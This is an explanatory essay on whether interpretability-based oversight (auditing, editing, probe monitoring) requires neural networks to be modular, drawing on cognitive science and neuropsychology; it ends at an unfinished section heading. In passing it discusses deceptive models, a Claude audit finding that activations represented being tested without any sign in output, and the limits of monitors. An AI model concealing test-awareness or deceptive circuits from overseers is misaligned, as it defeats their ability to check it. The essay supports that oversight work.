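# Does oversight by interpretability require models to be internally modular?

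## What oversight by interpretability does, and what it means for a network to be modular

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. Much of the interest in it comes from safety. Developers who test only a chatbot's answers learn how it behaves on the questions someone thought to ask. If they could also inspect the computation behind those answers, they might find a hidden aim before release, remove a dangerous skill, or catch misbehavior as it happens.

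Oversight by interpretability seems to require that models have separable parts. An auditor can identify the mechanism behind deception only if that mechanism is distinct from the rest of the model. An engineer can delete knowledge of pathogens and keep the rest of biology only if the two are separate somewhere in the model. A module is a part that does an identifiable job and interacts far more within itself than with the rest of the system. Cognitive scientists have argued for forty years about whether the human mind has modules. Whether the overseers of AI models need them depends on what they want to claim about a model and on which of several properties they mean by "modular".

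### From text to activations

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two components. Attention, which consists of several "heads" working in parallel, moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither component replaces the list it receives. Leaving aside some rescaling, each one adds to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

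list after a layer = list before the layer + output of attention + output of the MLP

At any depth, the list is therefore the original list plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

A network's weights are the multipliers that connect one stage to the next. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at some layer for a given input, so it changes from one input to the next. A neuron is a single entry in such a list, usually one in the middle of an MLP. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the original transformer turns negative numbers into zero. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for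 Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the neuron then adds one fixed list of numbers, scaled by the neuron's value, to the residual stream.

Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, so interpreting a network takes more than labeling its neurons and tracing their connections. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find that attention heads and whole layers are no better as natural units. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other patterns in the activations that stand for something identifiable. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across many neurons, and a feature's strength is how far the activation extends along its direction. A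 set of directions makes up a subspace.

One explanation for the cat-and-car neuron is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy network that squeezes five features into two numbers and then has to recover all five. Features packed like this interfere with one another, so superposition is useful mainly when each feature is rarely active, which makes overlaps uncommon, and when the nonlinear functions can filter out the noise. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons with several meanings can arise without it. Shone and Dunlap also think the case against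 neurons has been overstated. In the language models they studied, a neuron rarely added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once.

Researchers find features in two main ways. The first is to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites activations as sums of a few of them. Researchers don't specify these features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one stands for. The second is to train a probe, a small classifier, on activations from texts they have already labeled, for example as harmful or harmless.

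Both methods show what information an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene on the network, for example by ablation, which means switching off a neuron, a direction or a larger part to see how the output changes. With enough interventions, they can propose a circuit, which is the part of the network's computation they think produces a given behavior, drawn as a graph of components or features with arrows between them. Barez and colleagues warn that such an account can be correct but incomplete, because other pathways may contribute to the same behavior.

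### Auditing, editing and monitoring

Oversight uses these tools in three ways. One is to audit a model before release. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lists sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs (circuit diagrams for a single response) among the methods it tried out in assessing the model's alignment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another method used in the same audit, in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude's activations represented that it was being tested, although its output gave no sign of this.

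Editing means changing the weights or activations so that the model loses a particular fact, skill or tendency. Monitoring takes place while the model is in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini. These probes are cheap because the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra cost is running a very small classifier. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some leading developers have begun using interpretability for tasks that include pre-release assessment and live monitoring.

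These uses support different kinds of safety claim. The easiest to establish is a presence claim, such as the test-awareness finding, which says "the model represents X" or "the model does X". A presence claim can be wrong, for instance because a probe detects something that only correlates with X, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. But it doesn't require examining much of the network, because good evidence for X stays good however much remains unexamined.

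An absence claim has the form "nothing in the model does X", and the main difficulty in supporting one is covering the whole model. Interpretability would be especially useful here because, as Barez and colleagues note, behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but can't verify that it is absent. Sharkey and colleagues discuss an ambitious approach called enumerative safety, which involves listing everything the model represents or can do and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) doubts that anyone can rigorously show that a model has no circuits for deception. An auditor might have missed them, and it's unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough. One reader replied that with 99.9% understood, you could run only the understood part and leave out the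 rest. This would work only if that part can run by itself, which requires the model to have a modular decomposition, meaning a division into modules whose separate descriptions add up to an account of the whole.

In practice, developers state absence claims as probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular way these models were trained, and the alignment assessment. An argument like this can have some force without a complete inventory of the model.

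Editing requires a further claim, that a change removes its target and affects nothing else. Both parts of this claim include an absence claim, since a hidden second copy of the target would falsify the first and an unnoticed side effect would falsify the second. Monitoring involves both presence and absence claims. Each alarm is a presence claim about a single input. The lack of an alarm is an absence claim, but a modest one, because it covers only one property on one input and the developer can estimate its error rate on test data.

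According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved toward work with nearer-term uses in safety, including monitors that inspect activations directly. It therefore matters which kinds of oversight don't require full decomposition.

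### What "modular" can mean

A network is structurally modular if its weights fall into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. One could check this without running the network, but the check wouldn't show what the groups do, since two weakly connected halves might each do part of every task.

A network is functionally modular if damaging or changing it can impair one ability while leaving others intact. The classic evidence is a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs ability A and spares B, and another does the reverse. The obvious parts to damage are sets of neurons, but Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a network can fail this test for neurons and pass it for subspaces. They distinguish three levels of modularity. Unit-level modularity requires the two functions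 to occupy separate sets of neurons. Orthogonal modularity requires only that some rotation of the activation space gives each function its own subspace, at right angles to the other's. Linear modularity is looser still and allows the subspaces to be skewed, within limits. All three levels use double dissociation as the criterion and differ only in which parts the experimenter removes.

An encapsulated module cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor put this property at the center of his account of the mind in 1983. A network could be functionally modular without encapsulation, because it may be possible to remove one part separately even if that part constantly uses the results of another.

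Engineers also use "modular" in a sense that has little to do with any of these. Barez and colleagues say the transformer has a "modular structure", meaning that its architecture consists of standard blocks repeated layer after layer. Every transformer has this structure, even if the computation it learns inside those blocks is tangled.

### Two quantities in two neurons

A small example shows how these properties separate. Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, and on some input A is 4 and B is 2. It holds them in two neurons, as follows:

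neuron 1 = (A + B)/√2 = 6/√2 ≈ 4.24

neuron 2 = (A − B)/√2 = 2/√2 ≈ 1.41

No information is missing, because a later layer can recover A by adding the two neurons and dividing by √2, and B by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 and dividing by √2. A lies along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and B along (1, −1)/√2, which are at right angles. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. For A's direction, this means subtracting about 2.83 from each neuron.

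| Intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A reads | B reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 1.41 | 4 | 2 |
| Zero neuron 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Zero neuron 2 | 4.24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove direction (1, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove direction (1, −1)/√2 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 | 0 |

Zeroing either neuron corrupts both quantities, so an auditor who ablated neurons one at a time would conclude that the network does not separate them. But removing either direction corrupts only the quantity it carries, which is a perfect double dissociation. The network is therefore modular in its directions but not in its neurons. It also has no structural modularity. If A and B arrive from two separate inputs, each input connects to each neuron with a weight of the same size, about 0.71, so the connections do not form strongly linked groups with weak links between them.

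There is no superposition here either, since two quantities fit into two dimensions. Suppose we add a third quantity, C, along neuron 1's axis, and an input has C at 3 and both A and B at 0. The neurons now hold 3 and 0, and the readout for A gives 3/√2, or about 2.12, although A is absent, so a monitor would get a false alarm. If an editor removes A's direction, the neurons hold 1.5 and −1.5, and C falls from 3 to 1.5 as a side effect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlap between any two features can be far smaller, but an editor still can't assume that it is zero. Superposition doesn't rule out modularity at a coarser grain, though. A thousand features to do with grammar could share one subspace and a thousand to do with meaning another, and the two subspaces could still be cleanly separable.

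Encapsulation is another separate property. Suppose, in the example where A = 4 and B = 2, that an earlier layer computed A by doubling B. The two quantities are still stored separately, so the table is unchanged and either can be removed at this layer without affecting the other. But A was computed from B, so if an editor or anything else upstream raises B to 3 before that computation, A becomes 6.

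The example also assumes that the directions are already known. In a real model someone has to find them, and a direction that works may not be the only one. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction in the residual stream that can steer a language model toward or away from refusing requests. They note that finding this direction doesn't show that refusal has no other representation in the model. The finding establishes that a representation of refusal is present, but someone who deleted that direction couldn't safely claim that none remained.

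The question of whether oversight needs modularity breaks down into narrower questions about which safety claims need which sense of modularity. A safety claim may say that something is present in a network, that something is absent, or that a change affects only one thing. A network may be modular in the sense that its weights fall into groups, that its abilities fail separately when someone removes neurons or subspaces, or that it has encapsulated parts. A claim *needs* one of these properties if no evidence could justify the claim about a network that lacked it. It isn't enough that the property makes the evidence easier to get.

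## What cognitive scientists have meant by a module

Cognitive scientists have long argued over whether the mind has modules, without ever settling on one meaning of the word. This matters for oversight because the meanings differ in how much someone can conclude about the rest of a system from understanding one part.

### Fodor's modules

The modern debate began when Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), revived the old idea that the mind consists of distinct faculties. He declined to give a strict definition. Instead he described nine features and called a system modular if it had most of them "to some interesting extent". Here are all nine, with examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009):

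| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system answers only a narrow range of questions | Recognizing faces |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever the right stimulus appears | English speakers can't hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central accessibility | Only its final output reaches consciousness | Listeners grasp a sentence's meaning, but not the steps that led to it |
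| Fast processing | It takes half a second or less | People can repeat speech aloud with a lag of about 250 milliseconds |
| Informational encapsulation | It can't draw on information held elsewhere in the mind | Illusions persist in people who know about them |
| Shallow outputs | Its outputs are cheap to compute and fairly general | "Dog" could be an output of vision, but "proton" couldn't |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuitry | Area V4 may be dedicated to color vision |
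| Characteristic breakdowns | Damage can disable it and spare the rest | Some people lose only the ability to recognize faces |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a set schedule | Children use single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24 |

*Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) explains encapsulation, the central feature of a module, by comparing a module to a special-purpose computer that can use only its current input and its own database. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them, so your visual system evidently isn't using what you know. The blink reflex is similar, since you blink when a friend jabs a finger toward your eye, however much you trust the friend. Fodor thought perception was much more intelligent than a reflex, because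 it draws inferences, but just as unable to use the person's other beliefs.

Encapsulation also helps to explain some of the other features. A system with less information to search can work faster, and one that has no access to your wishes will run whether or not you want it to. Fodor also thought that psychologists could make progress on an encapsulated system without a theory of the whole mind.

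Fodor thought that reasoning was different. He argued that "central systems", which settle what a person believes and decides, can't be encapsulated. He based this on an analogy with science, where anything a scientist knows might bear on any hypothesis. A fact about plants could in principle count against a theory about stars. Scientists also judge a hypothesis by how it fits with all their other beliefs, for example by whether it keeps the whole set simple. If ordinary belief works the same way, a system that forms beliefs needs access to everything the person knows, which an encapsulated system doesn't have.

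Fodor found this conclusion gloomy. He held that a science can succeed only where nature contains fairly simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do within the whole. Perceptual modules meet this condition and central systems don't, so cognitive science might be unable to explain thinking. If the same were true of AI models, auditors would struggle to explain deception and planning, which look much more like central reasoning than like perception.

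### Is even perception encapsulated?

In 2006 the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that perception and language mostly lack Fodor's features as well. One of his examples was the McGurk effect. People who watch a mouth say "ga" while a recording plays "ba" report hearing "da", so what they see seems to affect what they hear. A defender of Fodor can answer that speech perception is a single module that takes in both sound and sight. This answer is harder to give for another illusion, in which people see one flash, hear two beeps and report two flashes, because no plausible specialized system handles both flashes and beeps.

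Context seems to affect what listeners hear too. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence is about an axle and "peel" when it's about an orange. A stored list of English words can't account for this, since both words are on the list.

Fodor had set three conditions for a real counterexample. The outside information must come from beyond the module's own database, it must change the perception itself and not a later judgment, and the affected system must be the one that normally does the job, not a backup for bad signals. The cough experiments arguably fail the last condition. Other apparent counterexamples fail the second. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target farther away than people who had thrown a light ball did. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study when the experimenters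 asked only how far away the target *looked*.

These conditions are reasonable, but the first makes encapsulation hard to test. Whenever information seems to leak into a module, someone defending the claim of encapsulation can redraw the module's boundary to include the source of the leak. Testing encapsulation therefore requires knowing beforehand where the boundary lies.

### Massive modularity

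Evolutionary psychologists proposed modules for reasoning, which Fodor had said was not modular. In 1992 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that specialized systems solve recurring problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, faster and more reliably than a general-purpose one. Because our ancestors faced many such problems, they concluded, natural selection would have produced a mind full of modules, including some for reasoning. Cosmides had already proposed a module for detecting cheats. Her evidence was that people often fail a logic puzzle that asks them to test an abstract rule, but do much better when the rule is about who may take a benefit and they have to look for someone who took it without being entitled to it.

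Critics reply that a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialized programs might have served our ancestors just as well. The evidence from brain damage is also weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social impairments.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gave the fullest defense of massive modularity, as this view is now known, in a 2006 book. Carruthers points out that Fodor designed his account for input systems such as vision, so anyone who extends it to central systems has to modify it. Carruthers modifies it heavily, allowing modules to share parts and to use some, but not all, outside information. The main remaining requirements are that each module can fail separately and that other systems can't access its inner workings. His account avoids Fodor's argument without refuting it,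 since Fodor denied only that central systems are modules in the stricter sense.

One of Carruthers's arguments is that a complex mind should consist of components that can change separately. Complex organisms evolve in small steps, and selection can improve one component only if that component can change without upsetting the others. Woodward and Cowie object that many traits don't vary independently. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental machinery that makes the whole body symmetrical. Carruthers also thought that separately changeable parts must have no access to each other's workings, because a part with such access would have to change whenever those workings did. This doesn't follow either, since a monitor could work the same way whatever the details of the process it monitored.

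Carruthers also argued that every mental process must have limited access to information, because a mind that had to search everything it knew before each decision would never finish. But a process can have access to a whole database and search only a little of it, just as someone can look up a date without reading the entire library. The difference between access and use also somewhat weakens Fodor's pessimism. Even if a reasoner *could* consult any belief, an observer might be able to trace the few it did consult for a particular decision. That would explain the decision, though it wouldn't show what the reasoner might consult next time.

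Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, loosened the concept further. They define a module as a mechanism that is specialized for some function and processes only inputs of a certain form, though it may have access to information from all over the mind. They note that biologists have no checklist that covers the liver, the eyes and hair follicles, although each is a specialized structure. A system can therefore be a module even if an experiment shows that it is unencapsulated. They conclude that asking what a system computes is more useful than asking whether it is modular.

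This definition makes the claim of massive modularity much easier to believe, but we can infer much less from the claim. A part can be specialized even if the rest of the system can't work without it, as the heart is in the body.

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that the two sides misunderstood each other because they were describing the mind at different levels. On their account, evolutionary psychologists describe it at a functional level, as mechanisms that do particular things, so by "module" they simply mean a specialized mechanism. Their opponents describe it at an intentional level, where there is a central agent with beliefs and desires, and a module is something that operates outside that agent's influence. Encapsulation makes sense only at the intentional level, so evidence against encapsulation doesn't count against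 specialization.

Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that the camps don't divide this neatly. Most defenders of massive modularity require modules to be domain specific as well as specialized, and some opponents treat domain specificity, rather than encapsulation, as the main test. If so, the camps really do disagree about how much of the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms. Pietraszewski and Wertz's warning is still useful, because it's easy to find a specialized part and assume that it is also isolated. In an artificial network, at least, one can ask whether a part is isolated without bringing in a central agent, because the question is just which activations can affect it.

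### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, described a less demanding kind of separateness in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), two decades before Fodor's book. He thought that most complex systems, from organisms to business firms, are hierarchies of subsystems that are themselves made of smaller subsystems. He also thought that most are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each subsystem and weak, but not negligible, between subsystems.

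His illustration was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, no heat escapes from the building, and heat passes 100 times as easily between cubicles in the same room as between cubicles in different rooms:

rate of change of a cubicle's temperature (degrees per hour) = 1 × (difference from the other cubicle in the room) + 0.01 × (sum of the differences from the two cubicles in the other room)

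If the cubicles start at 24 and 16 degrees in one room and at 12 and 8 in the other, then after three hours both cubicles in the first room are at about 19.4 degrees and both in the second are at about 10.6. Each room has evened out with little influence from the other. After three days the rooms have reached 15.3 and 14.7 degrees, which can't be predicted from one room alone. But to predict the second room's average, all you need to know about the first room is its average, not which of its cubicles was warmer. Simon concluded that the parts of a nearly decomposable system behave almost independently in the short run, and that in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

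Simon used a parable to explain why such systems should be common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, they have to put down what they're working on, and it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in a single run of 1,000 steps. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 runs of ten steps.

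Say the chance of an interruption is 1% at each step. Tempus then gets through a run of 1,000 steps about 4 times in 100,000 attempts, while Hora gets through a run of ten about 90% of the time. The average number of steps needed to complete an unbroken run of n is:

(1/0.99ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

This gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per run, or roughly 1,170 per watch, so Hora is about 2,000 times faster. Simon's own figure was 4,000, but Nancy Lynch observed that his calculation was wrong by about a factor of two, according to teaching notes from MIT.

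The error doesn't affect Simon's point that evolution will produce complex things much sooner if it can build them from stable intermediate forms. This lends some support to Carruthers's evolutionary argument. However, the parable is about how a system is assembled, and the parts could still become densely connected later. The parable also applies poorly to artificial neural networks, because ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights together, a little at a time, without finishing some parts first.

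### Shared parts

In the 1980s, connectionists such as David Rumelhart and James McClelland modeled the mind with artificial neural networks. Many of their models used distributed representations, with each concept represented by a pattern across many units and each unit taking part in many concepts. One network learned the past tenses of English verbs, using a single set of connections for both regular verbs such as "walk" and irregular ones such as "go", where many linguists had expected a rule and a separate list of exceptions. No component of the network held the rule. Distributed representation doesn't exclude every kind of module, though, because two quantities can share all their neurons and still lie along separate directions.

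The brain also seems to use the same parts for different tasks. Anderson (2010) argued in *Neural reuse* that evolution and development commonly put circuits established for one purpose to new uses, often while keeping the old one. The fusiform face area, which neuroscientists once thought was dedicated to faces, also takes part in recognizing cars and birds. Broca's area, long associated with producing speech, also has a role in recognizing and sequencing actions.

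The phonetician Björn Lindblom, in *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), doubted that reuse is a fundamental principle of the brain. He pointed to reuse in chemistry, genetics and language, and suggested that the cases in the brain could be a lucky convergence of separate phenomena. This challenges Anderson's explanation for shared circuits, but not the claim that circuits are shared.

Reuse is clearly evidence against the idea that each module has its own brain region, but less clearly evidence against modules altogether. Anderson allowed that a function could be domain specific and encapsulated without having its own tissue, much as two programs can run on one chip. The philosopher John Zerilli was more skeptical, arguing in 2020 that the brain's separable units have little in common with the modules that psychologists propose.

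### What one part reveals about the rest

Only the inputs and database of a module, in Fodor's sense, can influence its output. An observer who knows everything about the module can therefore predict what it will do in any setting. The observer can also make an absence claim about it, for instance that a face recognizer takes no account of how much the person earns. That claim doesn't cover the rest of the system, where Fodor expected reasoning to take place.

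If the observer knows only that the part is specialized, as Barrett and Kurzban's modules are, they can infer much less. They can tell what the part is for and what form of input it accepts, but not whether another part does the same job or whether removing this one would damage the rest. With Carruthers's modules, the observer can at least expect abilities to fail separately, although damage to a part that several modules share could impair all of those modules.

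If a system is nearly decomposable, an observer can predict what one part will do in the short run, and can predict further ahead using a rough summary of the other parts. These predictions have a margin of error that depends on how strong the links between parts are, which one can try to measure. For safety purposes, the average strength could be misleading. A link that is almost always inactive, but occasionally carries the information that the system is being tested, would barely affect the average and could still change everything the part does.

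When a system reuses its parts, an observer who finds one function of a part can't be sure it is the only one. Someone who tested the fusiform area only with faces would learn that it helps recognize faces, but not that it does other things too.

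## What damage and decomposition can show about a system's parts

Researchers often damage a system to find out whether it has separate parts. If the system loses one ability when one place is damaged, that place presumably contributed to the ability. Neuropsychologists reason this way about people with brain injuries, and interpretability researchers do the same when they ablate part of a network. Neuropsychologists have argued about the method for much longer and have already found many of the ways it can mislead.

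### The argument from double dissociation

In the 1950s, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterwards HM couldn't commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order, so short-term memory seemed intact. The philosopher Martin Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010) why this isn't enough to show that the two kinds of memory are separate. Psychologists in the 1960s thought that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. If so, long-term memory would need everything that short-term memory needs plus something extra, and HM might have lost only the extra part.

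A single dissociation can also arise because one task is harder than the other. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but have trouble running. Nobody would infer from this that walking and running use different knees.

Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet had normal long-term learning. The accepted theory ruled this out, and when the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her it was theoretically impossible. Together, HM and KF form a double dissociation. The best explanation seemed to be that information can enter long-term memory by a route that bypasses the short-term store for spoken digits.

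Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, described double dissociation as what "conclusive proof" required. It falls short of proof, because the argument needs several premises:

1. Before their injuries, the two patients' minds had the same basic organization.
2. Damage only takes things away. The undamaged parts go on working as before, and no new ones appear.
3. The two tasks don't simply make different demands on one shared resource.
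4. No arrangement without separate parts for the two tasks explains the pattern as well.

If all four premises hold, each task probably depends on at least one part that the other doesn't require. Researchers can guarantee the first premise in artificial networks by damaging two copies of the same network, but the other three remain open to doubt.

Shallice showed in 1988 how the third could fail. Suppose one system performs both tasks. Task I survives light damage and then collapses, while task II declines steadily. Two patients might then have scores like these:

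| | Share of the system left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B | 25% | 5% | 25% |

Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation even if they differ only in how much of a single system they have left. Patient A may do better at task I than at task II, and patient B the reverse, while A beats B at both. Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task, requiring A to beat B on task I and B to beat A on task II. If they differ only in how much of one system they have left, and having more never hurts, the patient with more will do at least as well on both tasks. A crossover between patients therefore rules out a difference in amount alone. HM and KF do cross over, since HM was better with digits and KF was better at learning.

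Even a crossover doesn't guarantee separate modules. Shallice's own counterexample was a pair of people with blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the center of vision but not at 15, and the other sees at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, although the cells that handle the two regions belong to one continuous map.

### Double dissociations without the expected modules

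Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the fourth premise by damaging an artificial network that had learned to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete, such as "rope", and half were abstract, such as "role". Each meaning was a pattern across 98 units, and concrete words switched on more of these units than abstract words did. A direct pathway from spelling to meaning produced a rough version of the pattern, and a loop of "clean-up" connections then refined it. Every word used both. On average, the damaged network read this many words correctly:

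| Damage | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections at the start of the direct pathway removed | 53% | 25% |
| 70% of connections into the clean-up units removed | 28% | 43% |

These scores cross over in the way Shallice required, and they resemble those of two real patients. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. A neuropsychologist who saw only the scores might infer separate modules for concrete and abstract words, but the network has neither. Concrete words have richer meanings, so they get more help from the clean-up loop. The network therefore reads them better than abstract words after damage to the direct pathway, and worse when most of the loop is gone.

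How much this weakens the argument depends on what counts as a module. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two damage sites do contribute differently to reading, and in that sense the double dissociation revealed a real division. But it would be a mistake to name the parts after the tasks that the damage impaired, because one part makes a rough draft and the other corrects it. Similarly, if a language model stops lying after a researcher ablates some component, the lying depended on that component, but lying may not be the component's function.

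Plaut's network had two distinct pathways. Malharin and colleagues tried a plainer network with only two sets of connections, one from spelling to meaning and one among the meaning units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most networks did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to a single set of connections had thus produced both halves of a double dissociation, though by a lenient standard, since a network could count as impaired on one kind of word if it did only somewhat worse on it than on the other. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more, which suggests that even this simple network had developed some division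 of labor.

Double dissociations can also arise by chance. Davies describes an experiment in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained one network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They looked for copies that kept at least 95% of their normal performance on one kind of verb, regular or irregular, and at most 50% on the other. In 126 copies, the damage impaired irregular verbs and spared regular ones. One copy showed the reverse, which was enough to produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett had already argued, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, that such cases are the tails of a bell curve.

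The 13,720 copies make about 94 million possible pairs, and only 126 of them, or roughly 1.3 in a million, show the double dissociation. Finding one in two patients chosen at random would therefore be good evidence against a single mechanism, provided that separate mechanisms made the pattern more likely. But neuropsychologists don't choose patients at random; they write up the striking cases. Someone who ablates thousands of components in a language model and reports the two that dissociate best has the same problem.

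Bullinaria adds that small networks exaggerate these effects. If a network has barely enough units for its task, a single unit can act as a module, and removing it has erratic results. In larger networks, the double dissociations he examined mostly became single ones, with irregular items more fragile than regular ones. The exception was that irregular items that were very common in training and regular items that were rare could still dissociate in both directions. How quickly the network lost each kind of item also depended on the type of damage. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) report in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* that modelers have removed units, removed connections, added noise or shrunk weights, often assuming that the choice makes no difference. Researchers who ablate language models have to make a similar choice, and a dissociation that appears under only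 one kind of ablation deserves some suspicion.

### Damage that spreads

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that the second premise, that undamaged parts go on working as before, is probably false in general because the parts of the brain constantly interact. Farah called this premise the "locality" assumption.

In one of Farah's examples, a patient called JBR could identify 90% of pictured objects after a brain infection, but only 6% of pictured animals and plants. JBR could explain what a compass was for but could say nothing about a parrot. Other patients have the reverse problem. YOT, for example, matched spoken names to pictures correctly 86% of the time for animals and 67% of the time for objects. The obvious inference is that the brain stores knowledge of living and nonliving things separately.

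Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, built a network in which some units represented what things look like and others represented what things do or are for. To decide how much of each kind of knowledge to include, they asked students to underline visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things, but by only 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things. Damaging the visual units mainly impaired the network's knowledge of living things, while damaging the functional units mainly impaired its knowledge of nonliving things.

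This resembles Plaut's result, except that damage to the visual units also impaired the network's *functional* knowledge of living things, although every functional unit was intact. The units in a pattern keep one another active. Most of what the network knew about an animal was visual, and without that knowledge the functional units received too little input to become active. Real patients show something similar. One patient who had trouble with living things could identify only 58% of animals from nonvisual descriptions such as "king of the jungle", a task healthy people found easy.

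Someone who assumed that damage stays local would conclude that the damaged region had stored both what animals look like and what they do. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake whenever an intact part of a network relies on the ablated part. The researcher could also underestimate what the ablated part did, because later components sometimes compensate for its loss.

The psychologist Max Coltheart defends a more modest premise, which he calls subtractivity. Under this premise, damage can impair or delete components and the connections between them, but can't add new ones. A patient can compensate for the damage only by using existing components in new ways. As Davies explains it, the intact components work as before only as far as the damaged one allows. Farah and McClelland's network is consistent with subtractivity, because its functional units follow the same rules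 after the damage but receive less input. Their result instead undermines the inference from "this ability disappeared when that part was damaged" to "that part contained the ability".

Coltheart also regards double dissociation as an inference to the best explanation, like most reasoning in science, and denies that it was ever meant to be a proof. Shallice agreed, and complained that some colleagues had begun to treat the inference almost as a matter of logic. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) argued that evidence from damage would constrain theories even if the mind resembled the less modular kind of network. Farah accepts at least some of this, since she has used the same kind of patient to draw conclusions about how knowledge is organized. Chater doubts that double dissociation can reliably uncover cognitive structure, but allows that even a single dissociation can count against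 a particular model.

The defenders are right about the logic, but an inference to the best explanation is only as good as the list of explanations considered. When psychologists drew theories as boxes joined by arrows, separate boxes were often the only serious candidate. Plaut's and Farah's networks added other candidates. For a large language model, whose internal organization nobody designed, the list is longer still and probably incomplete.

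### Damaging a chip whose design is known

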